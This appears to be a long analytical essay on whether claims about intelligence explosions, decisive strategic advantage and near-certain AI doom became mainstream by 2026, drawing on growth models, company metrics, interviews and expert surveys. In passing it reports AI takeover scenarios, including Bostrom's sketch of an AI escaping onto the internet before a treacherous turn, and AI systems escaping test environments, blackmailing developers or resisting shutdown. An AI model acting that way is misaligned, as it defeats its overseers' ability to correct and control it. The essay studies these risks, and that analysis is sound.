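The number r plays roughly the same role as the neutron count in Yudkowsky's uranium pile, but the equation also supports the reader who disagreed with him. If β is 1, r is 1.05 and the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress accelerates but takes about ten years to become ten times as fast. A value slightly above 1 gives people plenty of time to notice and react, so it matters how far above 1 r is.

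### A tenfold pace in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues take their values from Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data on three subfields of AI research. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. Across the subfields, λ averages 1.40 and β averages 1.01, which makes r about 1.4.

With these averages, each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. Software improvements currently double the efficiency of AI training about every 4.5 months, and Chan and colleagues use that as the length of the first doubling. Multiplying repeatedly by 0.76 gives the length of each later doubling.

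| Doubling of software quality | Length of this doubling | Time since full automation | Pace of progress afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 1.3 times the starting pace |
| 3rd | 2.6 months | 10.5 months | 2.3 times |
| 5th | 1.5 months | 14 months | 3.9 times |
| 7th | 0.9 months | 16 months | 6.6 times |
| 9th | 0.5 months | 17 months | 11.4 times |

After nine doublings, or about a year and a half, AI improves more than ten times as fast as at the start. At ten times today's pace, a year's worth of progress takes about five weeks.

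If the doublings kept shrinking at this rate, infinitely many would occur within about 19 months. Chan and colleagues say the equation fails at this extreme, because some problems have to be solved in sequence and chips have a maximum speed. They also expect r to fall below 1 eventually as progress nears physical limits, although nobody knows how far away those limits are. Economists have tested such equations only on growth of a few per cent a year.

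The estimates of r are also uncertain. Ho and Whitfill's 90% credible intervals for the three subfields are roughly 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. The first two include values below 1, which would mean that progress slows down after full automation.

Computing power also grew rapidly in the years the data cover, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from bigger computers, which would make r look too high. Most estimates also leave out improvements that companies make to a model after its main training, which could make r look too low. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by the number of people who had published papers in a field, and this could distort the result either way.

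The average λ of 1.40 is surprising because it means that doubling the number of researchers would make research about 2.6 times as fast, although Chan and colleagues themselves warn that extra researchers may duplicate one another's work. Halving both exponents would leave r at 1.4, but progress would then take about 32 months to become ten times as fast, giving a government more than a year longer to respond.

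### What could get in the way

The calculation leaves out every obstacle except the growing difficulty of research. Chan and colleagues discuss several others and find the evidence mixed.

Millions of automated researchers would have to share the expensive chips needed to run experiments. If the experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data available suggest that software improvements alone cannot produce an intelligence explosion. More efficient algorithms would not remove this limit, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training runs by the same factor. But researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and better prediction methods might loosen the limit. Nobody outside the AI companies has enough data to settle the question.

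The supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. Companies have partly overcome this limit in mathematics and programming, where a model can make its own attempts and learn from whether they succeed. This method suits AI research quite well, since an AI agent can change a training program and measure the result. It is less suited to biology, where cells and patients respond slowly and experiments are expensive. An intelligence explosion might therefore produce systems that are superhuman at AI research long before they are superhuman at medicine.

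Training a leading model can take three months or more, but the ninth doubling in the worked example takes about two weeks. Unless training became much faster, automated researchers could not train a new model from scratch for each later doubling, so most of the gains would have to come from improving an existing model. Chan and colleagues suggest this approach but say it is unclear how far it can go.

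A few tasks that AI cannot do might also delay everything else. A theoretical study by Davidson and colleagues, cited by Chan and colleagues, found that fast enough automation could in principle overcome such bottlenecks. But the study covered hardware as well as software, and there are no data on which tasks will remain difficult or how much they matter.

Chan and colleagues conclude that there is a coherent route to an intelligence explosion and that the evidence is consistent with it. They do not give a probability, but they say that AI may soon automate most AI research, that full automation within a few years deserves to be taken seriously, and that the stakes justify preparing now. An explosion could cause humans to lose control of AI systems or turn one country's modest military lead into a decisive one.

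### What the companies measure

Much of the case for rapid recursive self-improvement now rests on AI companies' own figures. Anthropic reported that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. The company also measured how much of its research and development AI completed with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

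Yudkowsky and Hanson had no such numbers when they debated this in 2008. AI's share of the work rose from 1% to 26% in five months, which is a very large increase, but it doesn't show how much faster the work gets done. The remaining 74% may also include the hardest parts, such as deciding which experiments should get scarce computing power.

Anthropic has some evidence on these harder parts. In an experiment it published in April 2026, nine copies of its model Claude worked on an AI safety problem, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing results through a common forum. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the copies closed 97% of the gap between a weak result and the best one possible, for about $18,000. Two human researchers closed 23% in a week. In another test, Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions.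 It matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

The length of the tasks that AI can handle has also grown. The non-profit METR measures this length by how long the tasks take human experts. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) cites a METR result of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, near the upper limit of what METR could measure. The length used to double about every seven months, but since 2024 it has doubled about every three months. Chan and colleagues extend the recent trend and expect AI to complete projects of several months by mid-2028. They call the extrapolation tentative and point out that OpenAI's GPT-6 still failed some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

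AI progress as a whole has sped up less than these figures might suggest. In August 2026 Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Earlier in the year, the company had used a rather rough measure of whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that most of the relevant tests had become too easy for Anthropic's models, so the company relied mainly on asking 16 staff members.

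Code is easy to count, but a company can produce far more of it without learning much more. METR (2026) listed some possible reasons. AI may write longer programs than a person would for the same purpose. Staff may use it to build minor tools that nobody would have bothered to write before, and which are worth perhaps 5% to 20% as much as ordinary code. Some staff may also enjoy programming this way.

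Experts also disagree about how much faster researchers would have to work to double the speed of AI progress. METR's reviewer guessed about 3.5 times, and thought this could happen within a year or so. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts it at around five times. Anthropic had estimated that doubling would take roughly ten times the gain it observed. Redwood's author took this to mean researchers working about forty times faster, and found that very hard to believe.

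With a λ of 1.40 in the equation, only 64% more research labour would double the pace. The comparison with the other estimates is imperfect, because they account for computing power and the model leaves it out. But all of them suggest that today's companies gain much less from extra labour than in the worked example, and Anthropic's estimate suggests that labour is hardly the bottleneck. If computing power holds back progress this much, a tenfold pace would take far longer than a year and a half to reach, if it came at all.

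Chan and colleagues agree that the gains from automation are not yet large enough for an explosion, though they think newer systems are probably getting close. They want governments to require standard reports on how companies divide their spending between people, experiments and automated research, because r is hard to estimate without these numbers.

### Twenty-five researchers

A list of famous authors cannot show what ordinary AI researchers believe. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven of the researchers worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits.

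Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most reasoned that it would magnify every other danger and leave institutions too little time to adapt. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could improve themselves recursively.

These numbers probably overstate how common the view was. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, but only about one in seven took part, and researchers who dismiss the subject have less reason to spend an hour discussing it. The team sought people who had published on self-improving AI or attended workshops on related subjects, and asked the first participants to recommend others. It tried to include critics and did not claim to have found a consensus.

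People can also rank something as a severe risk without expecting it to happen. In sixteen interviews, participants raised technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven participants mentioned computing power as a possible limit. Fifteen distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas for it, and many expected having good ideas to be harder for AI. A doctoral student argued that nobody can tell in advance which idea will transform a field, so an AI would have trouble learning to recognise one.

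The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers. Every participant then working at a leading company reported regular internal discussions of recursive self-improvement, and some said their managers encouraged them. One participant said that an academic who raised the subject risked ridicule as "a bit of a crackpot", but that people in Silicon Valley discussed it freely. A professor from China said that most people there did not think an intelligence explosion was possible, and that Chinese companies mainly wanted to make money from applications.

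Company researchers may know more, because they see the best systems first and have watched earlier objections fail. But people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, and the companies need to impress investors. The interviews cannot distinguish between these explanations, and they took place before most of the automation that Anthropic measured in 2026. Some sceptics may have changed their minds since.

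Even within the companies, people who accepted the idea of recursive self-improvement did not necessarily agree with Yudkowsky. One company researcher complained that people treat self-improvement as something that isn't happening today and will suddenly work one day, when it looked much more gradual from the inside. Participants used terms like "intelligence explosion" in similar ways but disagreed widely about how soon one might come and how fast it would be.

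### From a possibility to a limit

Some organisations have asked for limits on AI self-improvement. Field and colleagues quote an earlier statement from an international meeting in Beijing: "No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval." This rule would still allow an intelligence explosion if a person approved each new system.

During the UN General Assembly in September 2026, three civil society groups went further and used AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) to urge countries to limit recursive self-improvement itself.

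The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, had called for international red lines on AI earlier that month. He told the Human Rights Council that a handful of men held almost unlimited power over the technology (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). He considered an AI too powerful if it escaped from its testing environment or blackmailed its developers to avoid being switched off (New Vision, *AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity', says UN rights chief*, 2026). A week later he wrote in an open letter that the companies' voluntary rules were "nowhere near sufficient" to stop autonomous models from getting around human safeguards (Global Issues, *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’*, 2026). A government could share these worries about how AI behaves without believing that it will improve itself rapidly.

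In its June report, Anthropic described full recursive self-improvement as one of several scenarios. In that scenario, only computing power would limit the pace of progress, and the company was least certain whether anyone could keep AI aligned. The Decoder reported that Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing the development of the most advanced AI. Companies rarely describe their own product plans this way, and Anthropic's decision to do so is hard to explain if its leaders consider the scenario absurd.

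### Months, not days

By the end of 2026, leading researchers and AI companies had come to take seriously the possibility that AI research might speed itself up enough to turn years of progress into months, and some of them measure how close this is. They have not adopted the one-week timescale that Hanson attacked. Even the worked example, which uses favourable numbers and leaves out most obstacles, takes about 17 months after full automation to reach a tenfold pace. Yudkowsky's 2008 fallback of two years has held up much better than "weeks or hours".

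The picture of a single AI improving itself has also changed. Chan and colleagues describe companies that run millions of automated researchers on a supply of chips that took years to build. AI companies now spend a larger share of American output than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. This effort resembles Hanson's large community of tool builders more than a lone program rewriting itself in a basement, though the builders may soon be software and work for the same few firms. Yudkowsky was right that people would take the feedback loop seriously, and Hanson was arguably right about the scale of the effort.

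Most of these people also don't say they expect an explosion. Sam Altman has said that OpenAI should have an automated AI researcher by 2028, but a company could reach that goal and then find that r is below 1, or that it has run out of chips for experiments. Even those most worried about an explosion are still unsure whether automation would lead to one. Yudkowsky, by contrast, called a fast, local rise in capability likely in 2008.

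## Did the claim of a decisive strategic advantage become mainstream?

Bostrom's claim that one actor could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all others, requires more than an intelligence explosion. If AI research sped up at all the leading companies together, none would pull away from the others. A company that did pull away would still have to turn better software into power over governments with armies.

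### What the argument needs

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that a fast enough takeoff would turn a small lead into a large one, that a large lead would bring power, and that whoever held this power could make it permanent.

A small lead grows only if the leader speeds up first and the others cannot copy its advances. Imitation usually helps followers keep up, but Bostrom thought a developer far behind might no longer be able to use the leader's discoveries. He also expected an AI to keep secrets better than a company does, because its parts would not take bribes or leave for a competitor.

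Christiano disagreed in a guest post for Grace's reading group. He wrote that new technologies normally spread around the world, or at least through one country or wartime alliance. A small group with a valuable invention usually sells or leases it, since an invention is worth more when more people use it. He thought a sudden jump in productivity could make AI an exception, but considered such a jump unlikely.

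A large lead brings power only if it includes abilities useful for winning conflicts. Bostrom listed hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons research, and expected a superintelligence to excel at all of them. Grace pointed out that the AI would also have to act as a single unit. If thousands of organisations ran copies of the same system for their own purposes, the copies could together outproduce humanity without giving anyone control of the world.

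Finally, the winner has to use its power. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and Bostrom thought it might have been able to dominate the world. Some prominent intellectuals, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, favoured launching or threatening a first strike. In 1946 the US government instead proposed handing nuclear technology to an international agency, but Stalin refused.

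Bostrom gave several reasons why people with a decisive strategic advantage hold back from using it. Conquest is costly, and states rarely risk everything for a chance of more. Conspirators also have reason to fear one another. If sixty members of a group of a hundred seize power from the other forty, thirty-five of the sixty can then do the same to the other twenty-five. A single AI would not have this problem and might be more willing to gamble. Bostrom therefore thought a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to turn a temporary advantage into a singleton, his term for a world with one decision-making agency at the top.

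### A lead of three months

To see how a change of pace affects a lead, suppose one developer is three months ahead of its rival when its progress suddenly becomes ten times as fast. In Chan and colleagues' worked example, reaching that pace took about 17 months of full automation. The table measures everything in months of progress at today's pace, counted from the rival's starting point.

| Months since the leader sped up | Leader's level | Gap to a rival that speeds up after three months | Gap to a rival that never speeds up |
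|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 33 | 30 | 30 |
| 6 | 63 | 30 | 57 |
| 12 | 123 | 30 | 111 |

After six months, the leader has added 60 months of progress to its original three-month lead. A rival that never speeds up has added six and is 57 months behind. A rival that speeds up after three months has added 33 and is 30 months behind. But at its new pace, the second rival can reach the leader's current level in three months, so the lead in calendar time is still three months.

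The second rival is the more natural assumption, because after three months it reaches the level at which the leader sped up. To stay slow, it would have to lack chips, fail to find the method or be sabotaged. Theft could close the gap much sooner. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that the best openly available models trailed the best closed ones by about four months, so it is realistic for a leader to be a few months ahead, but also for many followers to be that close behind.

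The leader's goal determines whether the 30 months of progress or the three calendar months matter more. If the length of tasks that AI can complete kept doubling every three months, 30 months of progress would mean ten doublings, and the leader's systems could handle tasks about a thousand times as long as the rival's could. That might be decisive in a contest between hackers. But a leader that needs to build missile defences or a fleet of drones has only three months before its rival learns what the leader knows now.

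The gap also depends on how fast both developers progress afterwards. If both later progress twenty times as fast as today, a three-month delay equals 60 months of progress at today's pace. If the leader reaches a limit at month six and stops improving, the rival catches up at month nine.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, thought that even a gradual takeoff might be enough for a decisive strategic advantage. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argued from historical cases, and he described it as at best one argument among many. In a comment on Grace's post, he defended another reader's comparison with the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires. According to this comparison, a few hundred men had won with the help of local rebels, and an AI might likewise advise one side in a human war and end up in charge. Other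 commenters objected that the Spanish also had disease on their side and far more than a few hundred allies.

### From the machine to its owner

Bostrom worried about both the project that builds the first superintelligence and the superintelligence itself. He expected the project to have a decisive advantage, but thought the machine would hold that power more directly and could turn against its makers. In the takeover he sketched, the AI gets onto the internet and gathers money and human helpers before its treacherous turn.

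Ten years later, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the claim mainly to countries. In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he wrote that superintelligence would give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". He feared that authoritarian governments would use superintelligence to conquer the world and control their own people.

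In *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues traced this difference to a disagreement about control. Proponents of the "dominance doctrine" expect the first actor to build superintelligence to keep it under control and use it to overpower everyone else. Proponents of the "extinction doctrine" expect similarly rapid progress but think humanity will lose control of the superintelligence. Proponents of the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over much human work without letting anyone rule the world or causing human extinction.

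Whether a person fears an AI's owner or the AI itself therefore depends largely on how hard they think alignment is, because that affects whether they expect the owner to stay in control.

The paper classifies published statements and does not count how many experts hold each view. Its four authors work at the campaign group ControlAI and the AI company Conjecture. Some people fit several of the paper's categories. It cites Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* both as a source for the dominance doctrine and as an example of the replacement doctrine. Elsewhere it quotes Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance of catastrophe, a figure that includes deliberate misuse.

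*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) brought the claim about states to a wider security audience. Dan Hendrycks had organised the one-sentence statement on extinction, Eric Schmidt was a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They distinguished two sizes of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue others, for instance with a cyberweapon that destroys their infrastructure, but could not neutralise their nuclear deterrent. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also neutralise that deterrent, and would then control its rivals' fate.

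A strategic monopoly is close to Bostrom's decisive advantage, with a government as the winner. But Hendrycks and colleagues thought that a country that automated AI research at full speed would probably lose control, even with the best existing safeguards. A race for monopoly might then hand "the final victory not to any state, but to the AIs themselves".

Chan and colleagues wrote that the checks on power between states, companies and branches of government work only while no actor can vastly outthink and outperform the rest. An intelligence explosion could give one actor that ability, so a modest military lead might become decisive, for example in cyberspace. People with secret access to the best systems might also threaten institutions from within, perhaps by persuading key decision-makers.

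They added that automating the work of the state could, in the longer run, reduce the number of people whose cooperation a leader needs. This weakens one of Bostrom's reasons for expecting human groups to hold back. A human ruler with a loyal AI workforce would have fewer fellow conspirators to fear, and so could gain some of the advantages Bostrom had attributed to a machine.

### Would the lead bring power?

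James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, argued in detail against the claim about states in a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. His main example was North Korea, which has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons protect it from invasion. Fearon thought an AI-driven boom would make a rich country richer but would not allow it to march into the capital of a nuclear-armed enemy.

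To overcome this protection, the leader would need either a near-perfect defence or a first strike that destroyed every weapon its enemy could retaliate with. A first strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stockpiles at the same moment, and thousands of steps would have to go right without a realistic rehearsal. A plan with a thousand independent steps, each 99.9% reliable, would work only about 37% of the time if every step had to succeed.

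The defender can also make the task harder by adding decoys, disconnecting its command systems from outside networks, or hiding weapons in the sea or in the attacker's own country. If a general chooses between plans by tossing a coin in private, even a superintelligence can't predict the choice, at least until the order goes out.

Hendrycks and his co-authors were more willing to imagine AI overcoming such defences. They suggested it might reveal submarines in a "transparent ocean", locate mobile launchers or make missile defence work. They also thought superintelligence could speed up all future military invention, so a list of today's obstacles may miss the decisive weapon. Fearon replied to this kind of argument that policy cannot be discussed if AI may have any power that physics allows. He granted that his case would fail if AI could control the minds of the right people.

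Fearon's argument persuades me less about the other countries of the world.

Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and a leading country with subnuclear dominance might be able to coerce many of the rest. Fearon's argument also concerns conflicts between governments. He wrote that he had no considered view on AI systems that act as threats in their own right, which was the original fear of Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

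Any winner would still face physical and organisational delays. Even a brilliant design for a drone swarm requires factories, supply chains and thousands of decisions by people who disagree. Jim Mitre of RAND, an American research organisation, told a US Senate subcommittee that adopting a technology well has historically mattered more than inventing it first. But *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025) describes a possible exception, a cyberattack so effective that the victim could not retaliate with its own.

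Better AI might also help defenders. Chan and colleagues noted that progress in fields where defence has the advantage could make the world more stable, and that the spread of technology could preserve checks on power. They did not estimate how likely either outcome is.

Hendrycks and colleagues argued that any state that seeks AI dominance should expect others to sabotage it, through anything from covert interference with training to attacks on data centres. They called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If they are right, a lead that looks decisive is hard to reach because it frightens rivals into acting against it.

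This deterrent works only if rivals can see the lead in time. Companies use their newest systems internally first, and Chan and colleagues warned that companies could automate much of their research without outsiders noticing. In the three-month example, the rival would have to detect the change, agree on a response and carry it out before falling 30 months behind.

A false belief in a decisive advantage could be dangerous too. Karl Mueller of RAND, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argued that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI. A government might attack a rival's data centres to prevent a first strike that was never technically possible.

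### Who accepts which version

Security researchers now treat the claim that AI could give a state a decisive strategic advantage as a serious planning problem, though many doubt it. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warned that expecting the first mover to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage could drive states into an all-out race. They proposed that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter its rivals' new weapons, so that it could get through the period without having to win the race. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) leaves open whether an early lead would bring lasting economic dominance or only temporary gains.

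Chan and colleagues accept that a state or a small group of insiders could gain such power. They can accept this without accepting Bostrom's scenario, in which one machine outgrows all its competitors.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, came closest to giving the claim about states official support. In 2024 it recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build highly advanced AI. Hendrycks and colleagues interpreted this as a bid for a strategic monopoly. But the recommendation was not government policy, and the commission was concerned with a race between the United States and China.

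None of the ten institutional texts from 2023 to 2026 accepts that an AI system itself could gain a decisive strategic advantage. Some describe parts of the danger, such as power-seeking in the EU's code of practice, but an AI could escape its developer and still be too weak to defeat the governments, companies and other AI systems that would try to stop it. Mitre, speaking for himself as an expert witness, told the senators that an advanced AI might become an independent actor on the world stage and resist attempts to turn it off. He did not say that it would overpower all the other actors.

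## Did near-certain doom become mainstream?

In surveys, AI researchers usually estimate the overall chance that AI will cause human extinction, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares make a claim only about what happens if somebody builds superintelligence. A researcher who fully agreed with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* but expected governments to stop development in time could therefore answer 5%.

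Few respondents probably reason this way, so the surveys are still the best evidence of how many researchers are close to certain.

### A median of 5%

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts sent a survey to everyone it could reach who had published at any of six leading AI venues the year before, and 2,778 researchers (15%) responded (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). Nearly all respondents gave a probability for an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, with human extinction as the example. They also answered one of three randomly assigned questions about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

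| Question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" outcome, assuming that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

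The means are well above the medians because a minority gave high probabilities. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) reports that the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 50% rose from 3% in the 2016 survey to 9% in the 2022 survey. That share probably did not keep rising, since only about one in ten respondents in 2023 gave such an outcome a probability of at least 25%.

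Near-certainty must be rarer still. On the general question about extinction or disempowerment, the mean answer was 16.2% and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers spread, was 23 percentage points. With that mean and spread, at most about 9% of respondents could have answered 90% or higher (by Cantelli's inequality, σ²/(σ² + d²), where σ is 23 and d is the distance from 16.2 to 90). The true share is almost certainly well below 9%, because reaching that limit would require all the other respondents to have given the same answer.

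AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 its *FAQ* still described the results as "coming soon". The 2023 respondents answered before AI companies had automated much of their own research, and some would surely give different numbers today.

### Did the questions produce the answers?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading the questions. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he thought many of the questions came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some asked respondents to assume that machines will eventually outperform people at every task, which not every researcher expects. He also doubted that most respondents had analysed the risk carefully, and he wanted funders to pay for proper studies of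 each risk and benefit. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it because the survey asked about extinction without naming a mechanism.

The assumption that Dietterich disliked cannot explain the 5% median. The question about extremely bad outcomes includes it, but the three about extinction and disempowerment do not, and their medians were at least as high.

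His doubt about careful analysis is harder to answer. AI Impacts itself calls experts' predictions inconsistent and unreliable, and recommends treating them as rough estimates. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that every AI policy already contains a guess about the future. She also argued that even uncertain guesses disprove the old assumption that nobody working in AI worries about extinction.

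Critics also suspected that worried researchers were more likely to reply. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by offering participants $50 and describing the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress". Of those who answered at least one question, 95% finished the survey. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same 5% median as the whole group. So committed campaigners did not create the result, although the 85% of people contacted who never replied might have answered differently.

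Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her survey invitation and guessed that other busy senior researchers had too. She was partly right, since researchers with more than 1,000 citations took part less often. But AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) found that citation counts made little difference to opinions. Among respondents with more than 10,000 citations, 56% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. The share was lower, at 48%, among those with twenty or more years in their field.

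### Only 3% worry most about it

A month after Yudkowsky and Soares's book appeared, a team at University College London responded to its title with a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers. Karanam's article for the team, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, suggested in its headline that the researchers were not.

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report the full results of their June and July 2024 survey of people who had published AI papers. About 3% of respondents named existential risk when asked the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

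The other 97% may still have been concerned about existential risk. Even the most common worry, malicious use, came up in only 11% of answers. O'Donovan and colleagues also counted alignment and control (4%) and disempowerment (1%) separately from existential risk. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance may well worry more about misinformation, which is already a problem. In the AI Impacts survey, 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

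O'Donovan and colleagues argued that asking for probabilities of catastrophe treats researchers as if they could see the future, and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. AI Impacts objected that the London survey had a response rate of only 4%, while the London team reported 7.6%. Both figures are correct, because 7.6% of the roughly 99,500 researchers invited started the survey and 4% gave answers that the team kept for analysis. AI Impacts' own 15% response rate includes anyone who answered at least one question, so the fairer comparison is with 7.6%.

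Another result from London is more damaging to the claim of near-certain doom. 87% of the researchers surveyed said that AI's benefits outweigh or roughly equal its risks, and only 9% said the risks were greater. Anyone almost sure that AI will kill everyone should be among that 9%, unless they expect the world to stop developing it in time.

### Why the numbers move

In a 2022 forecasting tournament that Grace and colleagues cite, AI experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38%. The superforecasters know less about AI but more about forecasting, and nobody can yet check which kind of knowledge matters more here.

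Tournament participants were also asked about literal extinction, whereas the AI Impacts question included permanent disempowerment, so some of its respondents may have given most of their probability to futures in which people survive without power. Later writers often omit this distinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), for instance, describes the survey's 14.4% mean simply as an extinction risk.

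Small changes in wording also affect the estimates. When AI Impacts asked one group how likely AI was to cause human extinction or disempowerment, the median answer was 5%. Another group, asked about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control AI, gave a median of 10%, even though one cause can't be more likely than all causes combined. Naming a mechanism seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine.

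In another experiment, researchers told college graduates the odds of some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then asked them to estimate the probability of extinction from AI in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered an ordinary question. AI Impacts doubts that researchers who are used to numbers would respond this way. It also points out that somebody who means 0.0001% would more naturally write 0% or 1% than 5%.

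Adding a 100-year limit should lower the estimate, since it excludes later disasters, but the median stayed at 5%. Perhaps most respondents expected any disaster to happen within a century, or perhaps people write 5% when they think something is unlikely but possible.

Asking about a much shorter period directs attention to other dangers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts which three of 24 risks concerned them most for the years 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 27%, followed by the centralisation of power with 24%. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky but expects superintelligence in 2035 could give the same answers.

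### People who already worry

People who work on such risks give higher estimates. In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in the field gave theirs ahead of the invitation-only Summit on Existential Security. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people answered 70% or more.

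The question did not mention AI, so the figures include nuclear war and every other cause. One participant put the probability of extinction itself below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. The organisers had invited people who already took these dangers seriously, and other researchers complained that the guests came mostly from one school of thought. If near-certain doom were the standard view anywhere outside Yudkowsky's own institute, one would expect to find it at such a meeting, but most of those who answered gave far lower figures.

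The public heard the claim mainly through the book, which became a New York Times bestseller. Some people shared its authors' worry but not their confidence. The philosopher Will MacAskill, who has long worked on existential risk, called the book disappointing and thought it relied on weak arguments.

Soares presented the book's case at Harvard on 11 March 2026. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the audience's beliefs before and after. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. The survey question was close to AI Impacts' general one but added the assumption that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which brings it nearer to what Yudkowsky and Soares claim.

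The median answer rose from the 40% to 60% range before the talk to the 60% to 80% range afterwards, and the mean rose from about 51% to 57%. Of the fifteen people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it, but that is too few people to establish a pattern.

The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who co-authored the study. Kestin and Soares acknowledge both problems. The results are therefore weak evidence of what the public believes, but they show that even sympathetic listeners who had just heard the argument and been told to assume no outside interference typically stopped short of near-certainty.

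### Individual estimates

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote that people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that his post drew more than 110 million views.

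Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, Fortune reported. According to the British radio station Gaydio, he considered the risk from present models low but worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement. The writer Cal Newport found this support from inside the company more shocking than the resignation. The title of his reply, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, treats the estimate as a threat.

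Hubinger's figure sounds similar to the 5% median from 2023, but it covers only ten years and has no upper limit. At a constant 10% per decade, the risk would reach 65% over a century. This doesn't imply that Hubinger expects 65%, because the risk may be concentrated in the years when superintelligence first appears.

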